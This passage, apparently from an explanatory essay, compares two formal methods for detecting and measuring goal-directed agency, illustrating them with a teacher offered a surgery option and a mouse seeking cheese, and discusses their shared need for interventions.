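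This approach can reveal a want that the agent cannot currently satisfy. We ask what the teacher would do if an application to train as a surgeon could succeed, which is a formal version of reopening the job. Suppose that surgery joins the other three options and she takes it. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, her score for the goal of being a surgeon rises from 0 to log 4 ≈ 1.39. If she goes on teaching instead, the best prediction is that she avoids surgery and is equally likely to take any of the other three jobs. Her score is then log(1/3) − log(1/4) ≈ 0.29, which becomes −0.29 under the sign convention. Both women scored 0 before surgery became an option. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure to altered situations like this one, but leave it for future work.

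They also criticise the earlier method, by Kenton and colleagues, for giving only a yes or a no and for requiring the researcher to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the slipperiness of the ice, which determine how the others behave. The algorithm finds an agent when the diagram of the mouse includes these labels and finds none when it leaves them out, although the situation is the same. But the algorithm is better at separating a real goal from a pattern that only looks like one in familiar surroundings.

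Both methods require the researcher to be able to change something or try out other ways of behaving, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. The agent must also know about the change. Kenton and colleagues' mouse can learn from repeated trials that the cheese has moved, but a teacher who gets only one chance to train as a surgeon has to be told about it.
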